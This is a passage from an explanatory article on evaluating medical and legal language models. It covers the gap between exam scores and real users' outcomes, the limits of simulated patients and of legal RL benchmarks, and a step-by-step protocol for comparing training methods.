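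Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the first message left out some of the information the model needed, and in seven of those the person added more symptoms later. Two people described symptoms of the same kind of brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The models scored higher on exam questions on matched topics than with users in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. With only three models and ten scenarios, this is weak evidence about correlation, but it does rule out using exam scores to predict how well people will do. Replacing the participants with simulated users didn't solve the problem, because simulated users got better results than real ones and the two sets of results were only weakly related. This is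 a reason for caution about every result from a simulated patient, including those on CRAFT-MD and in *MentalHospital*.

The study is limited as evidence about training. The participants were acting, and the models are now old. More importantly, Bean and colleagues compared finished models, so they can't show whether exam rewards widen or narrow the user gap. A better model might still help people more if it asked about missing symptoms and gave one clear recommendation, habits that a rubric can reward and multiple-choice training does not.

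### Thinner evidence in law

Chen and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on legal questions with exact-match rewards. With reinforcement learning alone, its score rose from 18.6 to 46.5 on LexEval and from 41.8 to 60.8 on LawBench, two benchmarks of Chinese law. However, a base model can gain a lot just by learning to answer in the expected form. The scores are also overall scores, so they can't be used to tell whether the model got better at advising a client or drafting a document.

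Hu and colleagues' experiment with statute citations is closer to open legal work, and its results are less encouraging. The reward raised the share of real citations but hardly changed how well the model applied the law.

LEXam could provide a better test, because the Swiss law exams it draws on include both multiple-choice questions and questions that require long written answers. A builder could test a model on both parts before and after training and have lawyers mark the written answers. This comparison would still not test the second gap, because an exam question states the facts. A client's first email often omits a date, a contract term or the place where something happened, and the lawyer has to notice what is missing.

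### An evaluation protocol

A builder can put these pieces together as follows:

1. Start with a model that can already hold a conversation. Train one copy on multiple-choice questions, one on short-answer versions of the same questions, and one on the multiple-choice questions plus open tasks with rubrics. Give each the same number of rollouts, and repeat each run at least three times.
2. Have experts write about 400 new cases. If two copies disagree on a fifth of them, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points. Prepare each case in four versions, as in CRAFT-MD: complete or incomplete, with options or without.
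3. Remove anything that identifies the copy, shuffle the answers, and have two experts mark the free-text ones separately. A judge model can mark the rest of a larger set, but its absolute scores mean little. MedPsy's 4B model scored 74, 66 or 51 on HealthBench depending on which of three models graded it, although the ranking of the five models tested stayed the same.
4. On incomplete cases, record whether the model obtained the decisive fact, how many unnecessary questions it asked, and what it did when nobody could supply the answer.
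5. Include at least 60 dangerous cases and report them separately. Even if a model makes no mistakes on 60, its true failure rate could be as high as 5%.
6. Randomly assign people to the model before training, the model after training, or their usual sources. For law, use people with an invented dispute and a choice such as whether to sign a settlement. Score what they decide, and record whether the model received the key facts, whether it gave the right advice, and whether they followed it.
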